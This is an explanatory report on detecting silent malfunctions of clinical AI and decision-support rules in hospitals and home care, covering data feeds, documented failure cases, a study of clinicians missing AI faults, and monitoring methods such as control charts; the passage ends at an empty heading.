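# Early warning of malfunctioning AI in connected hospitals and home care

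## What connected clinical AI is and what counts as a malfunction

Clinical AI is software that takes in patient data and returns a score, finding or text to the people treating the patient. Much of it now works on live data. In a *connected setting*, AI systems receive data from records, devices or other software during care and send their output back into that care. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices by March 2025 (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*). AI decision support is a routine part of operations at a substantial number of US acute care hospitals, according to *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026).

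When such a system malfunctions, it often keeps running. For example, a sepsis score calculated from a faulty blood result is still a number in the usual range. A *silent failure* is a malfunction that produces no error message and output that looks normal. To catch one, a hospital needs a *monitor*, which is software that checks an AI system and its data and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Where a monitor can attach depends on the route the data take.

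### The path of one blood result

A nurse in an emergency department draws blood from a feverish patient, and the laboratory's analyser measures lactate, which tends to rise in severe infection. The laboratory's computer puts the result into a message with the patient's identity, a test code, a unit and a time. The message is usually in HL7 version 2 format, which is, according to PathologyOutlines, the most common standard for sending orders, results and other patient data within health institutions.

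The message goes to an interface engine, a program that receives messages from one hospital system, translates them where formats differ, and forwards them to the next. Formats can differ even between versions of the same standard. An account hosted by AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a data-collection project that asked hospitals for data in HL7 version 2.5.1. The hospitals that could send HL7 at all could send laboratory data only in version 2.3.

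The engine sends the result to the electronic health record. A deterioration model can then use it to estimate the risk that a patient is about to get seriously worse. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) describe this part of the process at two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. Their sepsis model, COMPOSER, runs on a cloud platform outside the record. Admission, discharge and transfer messages from the hospital's engine keep the platform's list of current patients up to date. Once an hour the platform requests those patients' data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a newer standard for health data exchange set out in HL7's *FHIR Specification*. The model uses laboratory values, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medication to estimate the risk of sepsis within the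 next four hours. The platform then writes the score and the main factors behind it back into the record through an HL7 version 2 message.

A high score produces an alert on the nurse's screen, but only when the nurse has the patient's chart open. The nurse picks a response and can message the physician from the same window. A hospital can instead push the alert to the nurse's phone, but this adds a messaging service that can also fail.

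Scans take a parallel route in DICOM, the international standard for medical images and related information. In home care, data from a wearable sensor or blood pressure cuff usually passes through a phone and a supplier's servers before it reaches a nurse. Sending results back to the record system can be the weak point. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside design, with an extension towards remote monitoring, that includes a FHIR route for writing alerts back into the record. The record system in its reference set-up did not accept such writes, so the alerts had to be entered as notes through a product-specific route.

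A monitor could attach at five points on the lactate's path:

| Point | What a monitor could record | A fault it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Interface engine | Message counts, test codes, units | The laboratory renames a test and its results stop matching |
| Model input | Typical values, share missing | Lactate arrives in the wrong unit |
| Model output | Spread of scores, number of alerts | Scores bunch near zero |
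| Delivery | Alerts shown, opened and answered | High scores produce no alert |
| Outcome | Whether the patient had sepsis | The model misses more cases than before |

The San Diego team monitors two of these. A dashboard compares the median of every input with fixed limits, and the team evaluates accuracy biweekly. By publication, performance had not fallen far enough to trigger retraining.

### The kinds of AI concerned

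The simplest kind is a fixed rule that people write by hand, such as one that shows a warning if a patient's potassium is above a limit and the patient takes a certain drug. Prediction models such as COMPOSER instead use a formula learned from past records. Image readers mark suspected findings on scans, such as a bleed in the brain. Language-model tools work on text, summarising notes or suggesting diagnoses.

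Hospitals can chain these together. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes adding a language-model tool to COMPOSER to reduce its false alerts. The tool performs differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's state. The developers ran the combination on live patients in "silent mode", with its output hidden from the staff giving care. In a chain like this, a fault in the feed of clinical notes could suppress a correct alert from the sepsis model, even when that model's own inputs are fine.

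Some algorithms also keep learning in use. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) described an FDA regime in which algorithms stay "locked", or unchanged, after approval. Al-Horani and Tadesse describe a later route, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance what it will change and how it will validate the result. A locked model goes wrong when its surroundings change, and a learning model can also go wrong through its own updates, as when an imaging system gets worse at recognising rare tumours after retraining on new data.

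### What counts as a malfunction

*Malfunction* here means a lasting or repeated departure of an AI system from its intended behaviour. *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, similarly defines a malfunction as a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended", where the specifications include every claim in the labelling. The definition used here is narrower because the departure must last or recur, but wider because the system includes the feeds and delivery channels around the model. A broken feed can harm a patient just as a broken model can.

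An AI tool malfunctions when it persistently makes more errors than its specification allows. Feng and colleagues give the example of a tool specified to predict blood pressure to within 5 mmHg 95% of the time. The tool meets its specification if one prediction in twenty falls outside that range, but it is malfunctioning if three in twenty do so week after week. A single prediction can't distinguish the two cases, so a monitor has to examine many predictions over time.

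*Drift* is a change over time in the data an AI system receives, in its output, or in how the two relate to the truth. Write X for the inputs and Y for the correct answer. Guan and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same: younger patients start to arrive, but the same findings still point to the same diagnosis.
- P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same: an outbreak makes the disease more common.
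- P(Y | X) changes: a new guideline attaches a different diagnosis to the same findings.

Drift in the inputs can be harmless. If a hospital opens a clinic for healthy young adults, its average sepsis score should fall. A change in how common a disease is does more damage, often by worsening calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A model trained where 10% of patients have sepsis may underestimate the risk where 20% do. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury that kept ranking patients well for nine years while their predicted probabilities became less accurate. Drift is therefore a reason to investigate, but it becomes a malfunction only when the system stops doing what the hospital installed it to do.

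Misuse is also distinct from malfunction. A clinician who applies an adult sepsis score to a child gets a bad answer from a system that is working correctly, and the US regulation likewise lists user error separately from malfunction. The remedy is training or an interface that blocks such use, since the model has no fault to repair.

Three cases test the definition.

Suppose first that a correct model receives wrong units. The laboratory replaces its analyser, and lactate starts to arrive in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre. The numbers grow about ninefold, so a normal 1.5 becomes 13.5. The model's code still runs as written, and the manufacturer could argue that the device met its specifications. For the hospital this is still a malfunction, because the connected system no longer produces usable risk scores. COMPOSER includes a check that marks inputs unlike its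 training data as "indeterminate", so a unit error there might leave many patients with no usable score, rather than the alarming scores one would expect.

An accurate model whose alerts nobody reads is harder to classify, and much depends on where the alerts stop. If they go to the phone of a nurse who no longer works there, the system is malfunctioning. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* uses a similarly broad definition, counting user-interface problems and conflicts between alerts among the causes of alert malfunction. If the alerts arrive and staff dismiss them, the AI is behaving as intended and the problem is workload, trust or a badly chosen threshold. The patient may be no better off, though, and both problems raise the share of alerts left unacknowledged. Nurses at San Diego left about 5.9% of alerts unacknowledged, and a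 jump to 50% would need explaining whatever its cause. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, warn that attention to algorithmic performance alone risks playing down the people around the system.

The last case is a supplier's update that changes behaviour but not average accuracy. For example, an image reader might get 90 scans in 100 right both before and after an update, but its errors, once scattered, now fall mostly on small bleeds. In a study that Guan and colleagues cite, researchers put the same radiology examination questions to GPT-4 several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. If the hospital specified only average accuracy as the intended behaviour, the image reader has not malfunctioned, but it has if the hospital also specified results for particular findings and patient groups that the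 reader no longer meets. Scaldaferri, Puca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* that any algorithm update, new input, changed threshold or altered interface should trigger a documented assessment. This is a planning proposal for a platform not yet in use, but it suggests a sensible default of treating an unannounced change as a suspected malfunction until someone has checked it.

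### Malfunction alarms, patient alerts and the meaning of "early"

In hospitals, "early warning" usually refers to warnings about patients, and *Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources for Inpatient Deterioration Detection With Time-Series Vital Signs* (Tseng, Su and Lai, 2022) uses "early warning systems" in that sense. Such a warning is a *patient alert*, which a clinical AI system or rule sends to the bedside. A *malfunction alarm* tells the people who maintain an AI system that it may be failing. It concerns every patient whose data the system has processed since the fault began.

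Clinical alerts and malfunction alarms can move in opposite directions. If the lactate feed breaks, sepsis alerts may drop sharply or stop, and that drop should set off the malfunction alarm. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* notes that defects which produce too few alerts can go undetected for long periods. A nurse can complain about an alert that should not be there, but nothing prompts a complaint when an alert fails to appear.

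"Early" can mean before harm, or before people would have noticed the fault unaided. The aim is to warn before harm, but this is hard to guarantee because a fault in a sepsis model could hurt someone within hours. It is easier to test whether the alarm came before people noticed, by comparing its date with the date staff first reported a problem.

### The measures in one example

Suppose an emergency department treats 1,000 patients a month, of whom 50 have sepsis. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags. At 80%, the level at which Boussina and colleagues set COMPOSER, the model flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct. Earlier work had put COMPOSER's at 20.1% for that setting. If we round this to 20%, the model flags 200 patients, 160 of whom do not have sepsis. These 160 false patient alerts are part of the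 model's normal operation.

Nobody can calculate either figure without *labels*, the correct answers for each case, and these come late. The San Diego definition of sepsis requires at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, so the label for a patient who arrives on Monday cannot be complete before about Friday. Other labels take months, and some never arrive.

A monitor could count missed cases at the end of each month and raise an alarm at 17 or more out of 50. While the model keeps its 80% sensitivity, chance alone produces that many misses in 1.4% of months, or about once in six years. This is the monitor's *false alarm rate*, how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. If a fault cuts sensitivity to 70%, the monitor has a 32% chance of raising the alarm each month, so the *detection delay*, the time between the start of the malfunction and the alarm, averages about three months.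 In that time the model misses about 16 patients it would otherwise have flagged. Lowering the limit to 14 misses shortens the average delay to about six weeks but raises the false alarm rate to 11% of months, or more than one a year.

### Algorithmovigilance, and the order of the work

The wider practice is called *algorithmovigilance*, after pharmacovigilance, the tracking of harmful effects of drugs in real-world use. In *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), the Regenstrief Institute credits the word to Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher who was then its president. Balendran and colleagues date his proposal to 2021, when he published a commentary on it, but the word is older. The institute's *Algorithmovigilance* (2019) records a panel under that title, with Embí as moderator. In Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an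 Algorithmovigilance Movement*, Embí recalls using the word at a research-network meeting in Portland, Oregon.

Embí has since widened his definition. In 2019 it was the systematic monitoring of algorithms to evaluate and respond to their health effects. The 2021 version, which Embí (2024) repeated to a federal advisory committee, also includes understanding and preventing adverse effects. Models resemble drugs in that early testing can miss important problems. Balendran and colleagues point out that studies before a drug's approval generally enrol no more than 3,000 people, too few to reveal rare reactions, and testing a model at one or two hospitals leaves similar blind spots. The comparison is weaker because a model's data feed can change overnight, unlike a tablet's formula.

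Detecting malfunctions is one part of that practice. A team starts by listing the ways its systems can fail. It then monitors the data feeds, where a break can show up within minutes without any labels, and then the outputs. Accuracy checks have to wait for labels, but a second AI system can cross-check individual cases sooner. For any alarm these checks raise, the team needs a named person to receive it and a safe way to keep treating patients while the fault lasts. Finally, the team reports the fault to the manufacturer or the regulator, because other hospitals may be running the same software.

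## How these systems fail and why the failures go unnoticed

A team can best sort possible failures by where each fault begins, because the first trace usually appears there. Most of the well-documented cases involve hand-written rules and simple calculators. Much of what they show also applies to learned models, because both use the same data feeds and codes. However, an engineer can read a suspect rule line by line, which is rarely possible with a learned model.

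### Where faults begin

An AI system can work normally on the patients whose data it receives while a break in the data feed keeps it from checking others. In 2023 the breast screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland, tried out an AI tool as an extra reader of mammograms. An old coding error made the mammographers' sessions time out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, never reached the AI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that human readers found cancer at almost the same rate in these women as in the rest (10.2 and 10.3 per 1,000). The missing women were much like the others, so the AI's scores would have looked normal without them. The failure showed as a gap between the number of women screened and the number of examinations the AI received.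 Two human readers still saw every mammogram, so these women lost only the extra check. That check found 11 more cancers among the 10,889 women who had it. At the same rate, and allowing for the images the tool doesn't accept, it would have found four or five more in the missing group.

Code mapping translates entries in a patient's record into the inputs a tool uses. SystmOne, a record system for GPs in England, includes QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. In April 2016 the supplier, TPP, found a mapping error in the built-in calculator and corrected it that June, according to NHS England (2017). Errors may date back to 2009, according to an NHS letter published by Pulse, a magazine for GPs. They arose when the software filled in the calculator from the record. If the doctor cleared the form and typed in the details, the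 score was right. Up to 270,000 patients were affected, according to Digital Health (2016). The UK device regulator, the MHRA (2016), found that scores could be too high or too low, so the average may have barely changed. A clearer sign of the error was that the same patient could get two different scores, depending on whether the software or the doctor filled in the form.

An update to connected equipment can disrupt an AI system even when the AI itself hasn't changed. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that an AI tool recommended about three times as many women for further tests after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. The tool then needed a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. This kind of failure shows up as a sudden change in the share of patients flagged,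 on the date of the upgrade. The Aberdeen team knew of this risk and froze changes to its machines during the trial, but a change before the start may already have affected the results. The vendor recommended recalibration, but the team had neither the time nor the approvals to do it. The AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the site, though the difference could also be natural variation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI also needed new thresholds after a trial deployment at 12 NHS sites revealed a shift in the data.

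An alert can fail when medical practice changes but the software stays the same. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule that reminded doctors to check blood levels of the drug carbamazepine once a year. A new brand, Equetro, came onto the market, and doctors began prescribing it in place of an older one. Nobody added Equetro's code to the rule, so doctors got no reminders for patients taking it. An analyst found the fault after noticing a sudden dip in prescriptions for the older brand.

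The same study describes an infrastructure failure at a hospital that sent its scan orders to an outside service, which judged whether each scan was appropriate. For four days, a connection fault kept the answers from coming back. No alerts appeared, and nobody complained. An automated check on alert counts caught the failure when the daily number fell from more than 1,000 to zero.

Misuse is distinct from malfunction, but it belongs on the list because one person's mistake can become another system's input. At a Veterans Affairs (VA) facility in Columbus, Ohio, nurses pressed a button labelled "complete", believing it closed their review of a patient's medicines, but it made the medication order inactive. The VA's inspector general counted over 1,000 orders cancelled this way, for nearly 550 patients (VA OIG, *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety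 Issues Nationally*, 2024). Any model that used those medication lists would have computed its scores as if the patients had stopped their drugs. A monitor could look for a jump in the number of orders nurses cancel.

### Four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital

The most detailed account of how such faults start and persist is *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016). It examines four faults in the outpatient record system that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had built for itself.

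Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms but commonly leaves the thyroid underactive, so the hospital wants patients who take it to have a thyroid test every year. A reminder appeared if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. The rule behind the reminder identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the drug's code changed to 7099 in another system, and nobody updated the rule.

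For a year this had no visible effect. Patients already on amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, so their reminders continued, and patients who started under the new code weren't due a reminder until they had taken the drug for twelve months. After that, the number of reminders fell as long-standing patients came off the drug and new ones went on it, but the change was too gradual to stand out from one day to the next. In February 2013 one of the investigators was demonstrating the system's alerts and happened to choose this reminder, which failed to appear for test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day, more than three years after the fault began.

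The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and looked for unusual patterns. One reminder, for lead tests in two-year-olds, had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011, while the matching reminders for children of one, three and four carried on as usual. The log where engineers were supposed to record their edits showed no change to the rule since 2006. A bug had made the automatic log unreliable, so the investigators restored backup tapes from before and after the failure and compared the two versions of the rule. Somebody had added conditions on sex and smoking status, probably by mistake, and had left the values blank. The system treated a blank condition as false, so the rule could never fire.

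The other two faults produced too many alerts. In one, reminders began to appear for the wrong patients after a software upgrade that included a code cleanup meant to leave the system's behavior unchanged. A healthy two-month-old boy's chart showed reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear. In the other, a server restart caused a database fault in a separate drug classification service, which then reported that no drug belonged to the antiplatelet class. The record system therefore recommended aspirin or a similar drug for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking one.

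The investigators estimated the size of each fault by fitting a trend to the alert counts on normal days, adjusting it for weekends, and comparing it with the counts during the fault.

| Reminder | Duration | Difference from expected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test on amiodarone | Over 3 years | 9,774 too few | A demonstration that failed |
| Lead test at age two | 850 days | 176,708 too few | Plots of alert counts |
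| All reminders, after the upgrade | A few days | 859,182 too many | Immediate complaints from users |
| Antiplatelet drugs | 19 days | 69,592 too many | Early complaints, then weeks of searching |

These figures count alerts, and one patient can trigger the same reminder several times in a visit, so fewer patients were affected. Staff reported both surges almost immediately but didn't report either shortage. Four cases from one hospital can't establish how common this is, but they show that the number of missing alerts has little effect on whether anyone notices. The lead reminder, for example, lost about 208 alerts a day for more than two years.

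Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one such malfunction and 11 saw four or more a year. Twenty-four of the sites had discovered malfunctions through users' reports, and only 6 had done so by reviewing performance reports. None of the 29 officers was totally confident that existing checks would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and self-selected, and officers could report only the faults they knew about.

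### Sixty-eight cases from 14 sites

For the 2018 study, researchers searched beyond Boston. They held 92 interviews at five organisations, invited case reports from others, and examined alert counts and the reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts. They collected 68 usable cases from 14 US sites, most of which used commercial record systems, and sorted the cases by cause.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
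|---|---|---|
| Rule built wrongly | 14 | An age limit entered as 10 instead of 16 |
| Rule conceived wrongly | 11 | One type of heparin left out of the specification |
| New code, rule not updated | 10 | The laboratory renames its thyroid test from TSH to TSH3 |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import routine scrambles diagnosis codes |
| Move between test and live systems | 7 | An unfinished rule goes live along with a finished batch |
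| New value or unit | 6 | Stored weight changes from pounds to kilograms |
| Outside service fails | 4 | A drug classification service returns "false" for everything |
| Text and logic disagree | 3 | An alert cites the problem list but also fires on visit diagnoses |
| Switched on or off by mistake | 2 | A flu vaccine reminder stays off while the person responsible is on leave |
| Shared component edited | 1 | A disease list corrected for one rule breaks another |

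When designing a monitor, knowing when a fault began matters as much as knowing its cause. In 37 of the 68 cases, the rule had never worked properly in live use. A monitor that compares this week with last month can't detect such a fault, because there was no healthy period to compare with. Finding it requires testing before and after launch, or comparison with an outside standard. Monitoring over time can help with the other 31 rules, which worked at first and broke later.

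Alerts appeared when they shouldn't have in 33 cases and failed to appear in 18. The remaining cases involved wrong text or actions, or a rule that slowed the record system down. The gap between 33 and 18 probably reflects how faults were detected more than how often each type occurs. End users found 37 of the cases, and they are much more likely to report a wrong alert than a missing one. Another 17 came from reviews of alert counts, which the researchers had set up partly to find unknown faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that similar patterns still recur across organisations and traces them to changes in clinical recommendations, workflows, software releases and hospital policy.

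### What connection adds

At least 20 of the 68 faults began outside the rule itself, with a new code, a new value or an outside service. In a connected setting, one such change can affect many tools. This happened on a large scale with drug codes at the VA, which was replacing its record system and had moved five sites to the new one. The new system sends each drug's identification number to a shared repository. When a doctor at a site still on the old system prescribes something, the software there checks it against the drugs and allergies listed in the repository. An error in the transmission instructions attached wrong numbers to some prescriptions that the VA's mail-order pharmacy had filled.

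The system looked correct to staff at both ends of the connection. Patients received the right medicines and the new record listed them correctly. The older sites' software ran its checks as designed, but on the wrong drugs. The bad data went back to October 2020 and was discovered on 31 March 2023, when a doctor at an older site saw a warning about an interaction between two drugs that do not interact. As with the two surges at the Brigham, a false alert exposed the fault.

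Oracle Health, the supplier, fixed the transmission within a week, but the VA left the wrong entries in the repository to expire. VA OIG counted about 120,000 patients with such entries. About 67,000 of them had received prescriptions at older sites, and the VA did not know whether any had been harmed. Oracle Health had originally tested the data transfer only as far as the repository and had not checked what the older sites received from it.

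#### A wrong unit in a chain of two systems

A fault can also become harder to see as it moves from one tool to the next. Take the change from pounds to kilograms in the 2018 study and suppose that two tools sit downstream of it. The first estimates how well a patient's kidneys clear drugs from the blood, using the Cockcroft–Gault formula. For men this is

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL).

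The second is an AI dosing tool that recommends half the usual antibiotic dose when the clearance figure is below 50 mL/min.

A 60-year-old man weighs 80 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0. His clearance is 80 × 80 ÷ 72, or about 89, so he should get the full dose. After the change, the record stores his weight as 80, meaning kilograms, but the first tool still treats the number as pounds and converts it to 36.3 kg. His calculated clearance is then about 40, and the dosing tool recommends half the dose he needs for a serious infection.

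The fault is obvious at the first tool's input, because the average adult now seems to weigh less than half as much as before. It is much harder to see at the second tool's input, because a clearance of 40 is common among hospital patients and would pass a check for impossible values. The pharmacist sees a low clearance and a halved dose, which agree with each other, and may find this reassuring although both come from the same wrong weight. After that, the fault is visible only across many patients. Every patient whose true clearance is between 50 and 110 now gets the halved dose, so the share of patients on it should jump on the day of the change.

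#### Shared software and common causes

A *common-cause failure* is one fault that disables several systems at once, including a system and its monitor. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully and colleagues (2025) used internet scans to identify disrupted services at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). About a fifth of the disrupted services dealt directly with patient care. These scans cover only internet-facing services, so they can't show how many clinical AI tools stopped or whether patients were harmed. The outage was obvious, but if a hospital runs an AI system and its monitor on the same machines, a crash stops both and the monitor raises no alarm.

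*Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) argues that clinical AI now poses a systemic risk, meaning related failures that expose many patients across connected settings at once. One of the two cases it relies on is a sepsis model that Epic, a large supplier of record systems, distributes to hospitals across the US, so they all use the same assumptions and thresholds. When researchers tested the model at Michigan Medicine, it identified only 33% of hospital stays with sepsis. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, was 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

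The other case is a model for detecting pneumonia, trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% from the other, and the model had partly learned to tell the hospitals apart. Its AUC fell from 0.931 on images from those two systems to 0.815 on images from a third.

The two cases support part of the argument. The pneumonia model shows that a hospital may be unable to find a weakness using only its own data, and the sepsis model shows how widely a weak product can spread. Neither shows a failure passing from one hospital to another or affecting many hospitals at once. The Michigan results come from a single health system, and the pneumonia result comes from an experiment on stored images. The paper does not estimate the national burden.

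Better evidence for the mechanism comes from more ordinary software. An error in the VA's drug codes spread to other hospitals' safety checks, and the faulty QRISK2 calculator served 2,500 practices, according to Pulse. But the UK regulator judged the overall risk from QRISK2 to be low, and the harm from the VA's error is unknown. Shared clinical AI therefore seems to expose many patients to the same fault, while large-scale harm from such a fault remains a plausible prediction. Sharing also lets the supplier stop an error everywhere with one correction, though this may not repair data already stored.

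### Whether clinicians notice unaided

Clinicians report some malfunctions, such as a mammogram reminder for a baby. A plausible wrong answer gives them far fewer signs that something is wrong. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 48 participants, of whom 30 were qualified doctors and 18 were final-year medical students.

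Each participant judged 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that the researchers described as 96% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the second ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture shown with it came from different recordings, which was another clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the other half answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's.

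The share of correct final answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The second group's unaided first answers showed no significant decline, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second block on, participants helped by the AI did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Even in the first block, when the AI was most accurate, they scored below its 90%.

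After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants (six people) mentioned that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed. The task had only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so every correct answer there contradicted it. Participants therefore overruled the AI on 58% of the recordings in that block, yet most did not report a failing system. Some of those disagreements may have been guesses, since 58% is not far above chance, but participants could evidently reject individual answers without recognising that the system had broken.

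Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not protect participants from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, although the researchers had expected it to. In the last block, participants who decided first got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. One possible reason, based on the ratings, is that confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves more readily than a system they knew as highly accurate.

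Participants in this laboratory task had no patient to examine and no other test results to consult. Doctors on a ward have more information but less time and more distractions, so they might do better or worse. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. Reliability collapsed within 40 cases, whereas the amiodarone fault developed over years. The mismatched recordings in the last block also make it impossible to say which problem participants were reacting to. No group worked with an AI that stayed reliable, so some of the 37.5% might have reported a decline whatever had happened. Hospitals can't use the experiment to estimate what share of faults their own staff would catch, but it does give them good reason not to rely on staff alone. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect a malfunction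 because they can track results across many patients.

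## Checking data feeds, system health and alert counts

The easiest way to track an AI system across many patients is to use records that the hospital already keeps. Interface engines log the messages they forward, servers log their errors, and the electronic health record stores each alert with a time and a patient. A monitor that reads these logs needs no labels and no access to the model, so a hospital can use one even on a supplier's closed product. It can show that a tool has stopped, lost part of its data or changed how often it alerts. It will not detect a tool that produces the usual number of alerts for the wrong patients.

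### Six checks along the data path

It makes sense to check in the order in which the data travel, since the earliest check to fail usually points to the fault.

To check that a system is running, engineers can have it send a short signal, or heartbeat, every minute to a monitor that raises an alarm when the signal stops. Waiting for an error message is less reliable because a crashed program may not send one. The monitor should be on a separate machine so that it keeps working if the system crashes. Engineers can also log response times and error codes, since a server often slows down before it fails. These measures catch crashes, full memory and lost connections, but they miss any fault in which the software runs normally on wrong or incomplete data.

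Data can stop arriving while the model keeps running on what it already has. A monitor can record the time since the last message on each feed and the age of each result when it reaches the model. The acceptable delay depends on the feed and the time of day. Half an hour without laboratory results from a busy emergency department is suspicious at noon but may be normal at four in the morning. In home care, if one blood pressure cuff stops sending readings, the cause is probably a flat battery or a patient on holiday. If every cuff of one make stops within an hour, the supplier's servers are more likely the cause. Timeliness checks miss partial losses, such as one ward's results disappearing from a feed that still carries results from three other wards, unless the monitor counts messages by ward. They also miss old readings that a device resends with a new timestamp.

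The monitor checks the contents of messages by computing how often each field is empty and comparing values with limits. Limits on single values catch impossible ones, such as a temperature of 37.0 °C recorded as 370 °C. They would miss an error in which a change of unit turns a lactate result of 1.5 into 13.5, because a patient in severe shock can have a lactate of 13.5. The median of a day's lactates would reveal the error. The monitor has to read the fields before the model prepares them, because many prediction models replace a missing value with a typical one, which can make a lost feed look like a run of healthy patients. None of these checks detect results attached to the wrong patient.

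Checking codes and units means listing every drug, test, unit, department and scan description that a tool depends on, and comparing that list daily with the codes, units and descriptions in live use. This would have caught the drug code change that disabled the amiodarone reminder Wright and colleagues investigated. It can't catch a list that was wrong from the start. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving codes for how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the whole body. Each code on such a list can be valid, so comparing it with the live codes would reveal no error.

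Another way to test this part of the path is to extract the same patients' data twice. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford does this for its language-model tools, periodically extracting some reference patients' records again and comparing them with the copies saved when the tool was first tested. A difference can mean that retrieval has failed or that staff now document care differently. The reference group should include recent patients, because long-standing amiodarone patients at the Brigham kept the old drug code.

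The fifth check compares the number of predictions with the number of patients who should have received one. In Aberdeen, this comparison could have shown within days that many mammograms were not reaching the AI. The count of eligible patients has to come from a separate source, such as the appointment list. If it comes from the same broken feed as the predictions, both numbers fall together and the ratio stays normal.

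Finally, the monitor checks whether the output reached a clinician. The record system can log whether an alert appeared, whether anyone opened it and how they responded, though an opened alert is weak evidence that anyone read it. A hospital can also set up a fictitious patient whose data should always trigger an alert, and confirm each morning that the alert reaches a test account. This tests the whole path from data to alert, but only for one kind of patient.

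### Control charts on counts

Often nobody knows how many alerts a tool should produce, and the only available comparison is with its own past. A *control chart* plots a measure over time with limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. The usual version for counts, the c-chart, relies on the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently at a steady average rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so for an average count c the three-sigma limits are

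c ± 3√c.

Suppose a tool issues an average of 40 patient alerts a day across four equally busy wards. The standard deviation is about 6.3, and the lower limit on a daily control chart is about 21. If one ward's data drop out, the average falls to 30, which is only 1.6 standard deviations below normal. Each day then has about a 5% chance of producing 21 alerts or fewer, so the chart would take 18 days on average to raise an alarm.

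The weekly total shows the fault much sooner. It is normally about 280, with a standard deviation of 16.7. With one ward missing, it falls to about 210, which is 4.2 standard deviations below normal and well under the limit of about 230. A weekly chart has about a 91% chance of catching the fault in the first full week. Longer periods help because the number of lost alerts grows in proportion to time, while random variation grows only with the square root of time. A CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations as they occur, uses the same principle more efficiently.

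Weekly totals take longer than daily charts to show that a tool has failed completely. If all alerts stop on a Monday, a daily chart shows zero by Tuesday, but the weekly total may not arrive until the following Monday. A hospital therefore needs both daily charts and weekly totals.

A separate chart for each ward would work even better in this example. Each ward averages ten alerts a day, so the probability of a silent day by chance is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and a single silent day is enough to signal a problem. But when a ward averages fewer than nine alerts a day, the chart's lower limit is negative, so no count can fall below it. A ward that averages two alerts a day has a silent day by chance 14% of the time, and five silent days in a row there provide the same evidence as one on the busier ward.

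#### When the assumptions fail

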